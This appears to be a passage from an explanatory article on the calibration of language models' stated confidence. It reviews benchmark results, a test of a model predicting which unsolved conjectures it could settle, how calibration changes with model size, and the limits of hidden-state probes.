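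Results for recent models are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were about details that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The score was the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Guessing at random with 25% confidence scores 0.188. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367.

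This score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. It scored 0.103, which is better, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question answered only 70.5% correctly but scored 0.105, compared with the 0.208 they would have scored by stating 70.5% every time. The volunteer's confidence was therefore much more informative than the model's.

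A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy on one task and exceed it on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol on simple questions about charts, and its average confidence was 97.9% and its accuracy 97.1%. On harder questions about financial documents, it was still about 98% confident but right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was closer to calibrated. The document test had only 41 questions, and Sánchez found that several of the conclusions depended on how the answers were graded.

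Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, chose a task where existing answers and lenient grading could help the model little. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis and state its probability of settling each one, which was always at least 50%. After they removed conjectures that were already solved or badly worded, 87 remained. The model settled nine of them, with proofs or counterexamples that a computer program checked.

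The model's average stated probability was 62%, but its success rate was 10%. Its AUROC was still 0.71, so the conjectures it settled tended to be those it had rated higher. It settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the ranking to choose which conjectures to try first, but the probabilities were too inflated to use in deciding whether to try any of them.

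The AUROC has a standard error of about 0.1 because there were only nine successes, and the true uncertainty is larger because some of the solutions shared the same idea. The model had also left out every conjecture it rated below 50%, so the result is weak evidence of how well it recognises hopeless problems. Still, the pattern resembles the one in image segmentation, where the ranking of errors carried over to new data better than fixed thresholds did.

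### From small models to large ones

Stacey and colleagues didn't test models with more than 9 billion parameters because of the computing power required. Larger models may well do better. For questions with one right answer, Goloburda and colleagues report a PRR of 0.86 for GPT-4.1's stated confidence, compared with 0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B's. In ConfidenceBench, the larger model of each generation was better calibrated than the smaller one. Probes that detect invented details also worked better when trained on larger models.

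Larger models can still give unreliable confidence estimates, however. On questions with several right answers, stated confidence remained fairly reliable for GPT-4.1 but became far less reliable for Llama-3.3-70B, which is almost nine times as large as the 8B model. The results on conjectures and financial documents show that even much stronger models can be badly overconfident on unfamiliar tasks.

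Those results concern a model's statements about itself, so they can't show whether a probe on its hidden states would carry over. ProbeDrift's scores shouldn't be read as estimates for the largest models, but its comparisons give good reason to test a probe on a different task before relying on it. For most commercial models, only the developers can run that test, because outsiders can't access the hidden states and often can't see the output probabilities either.
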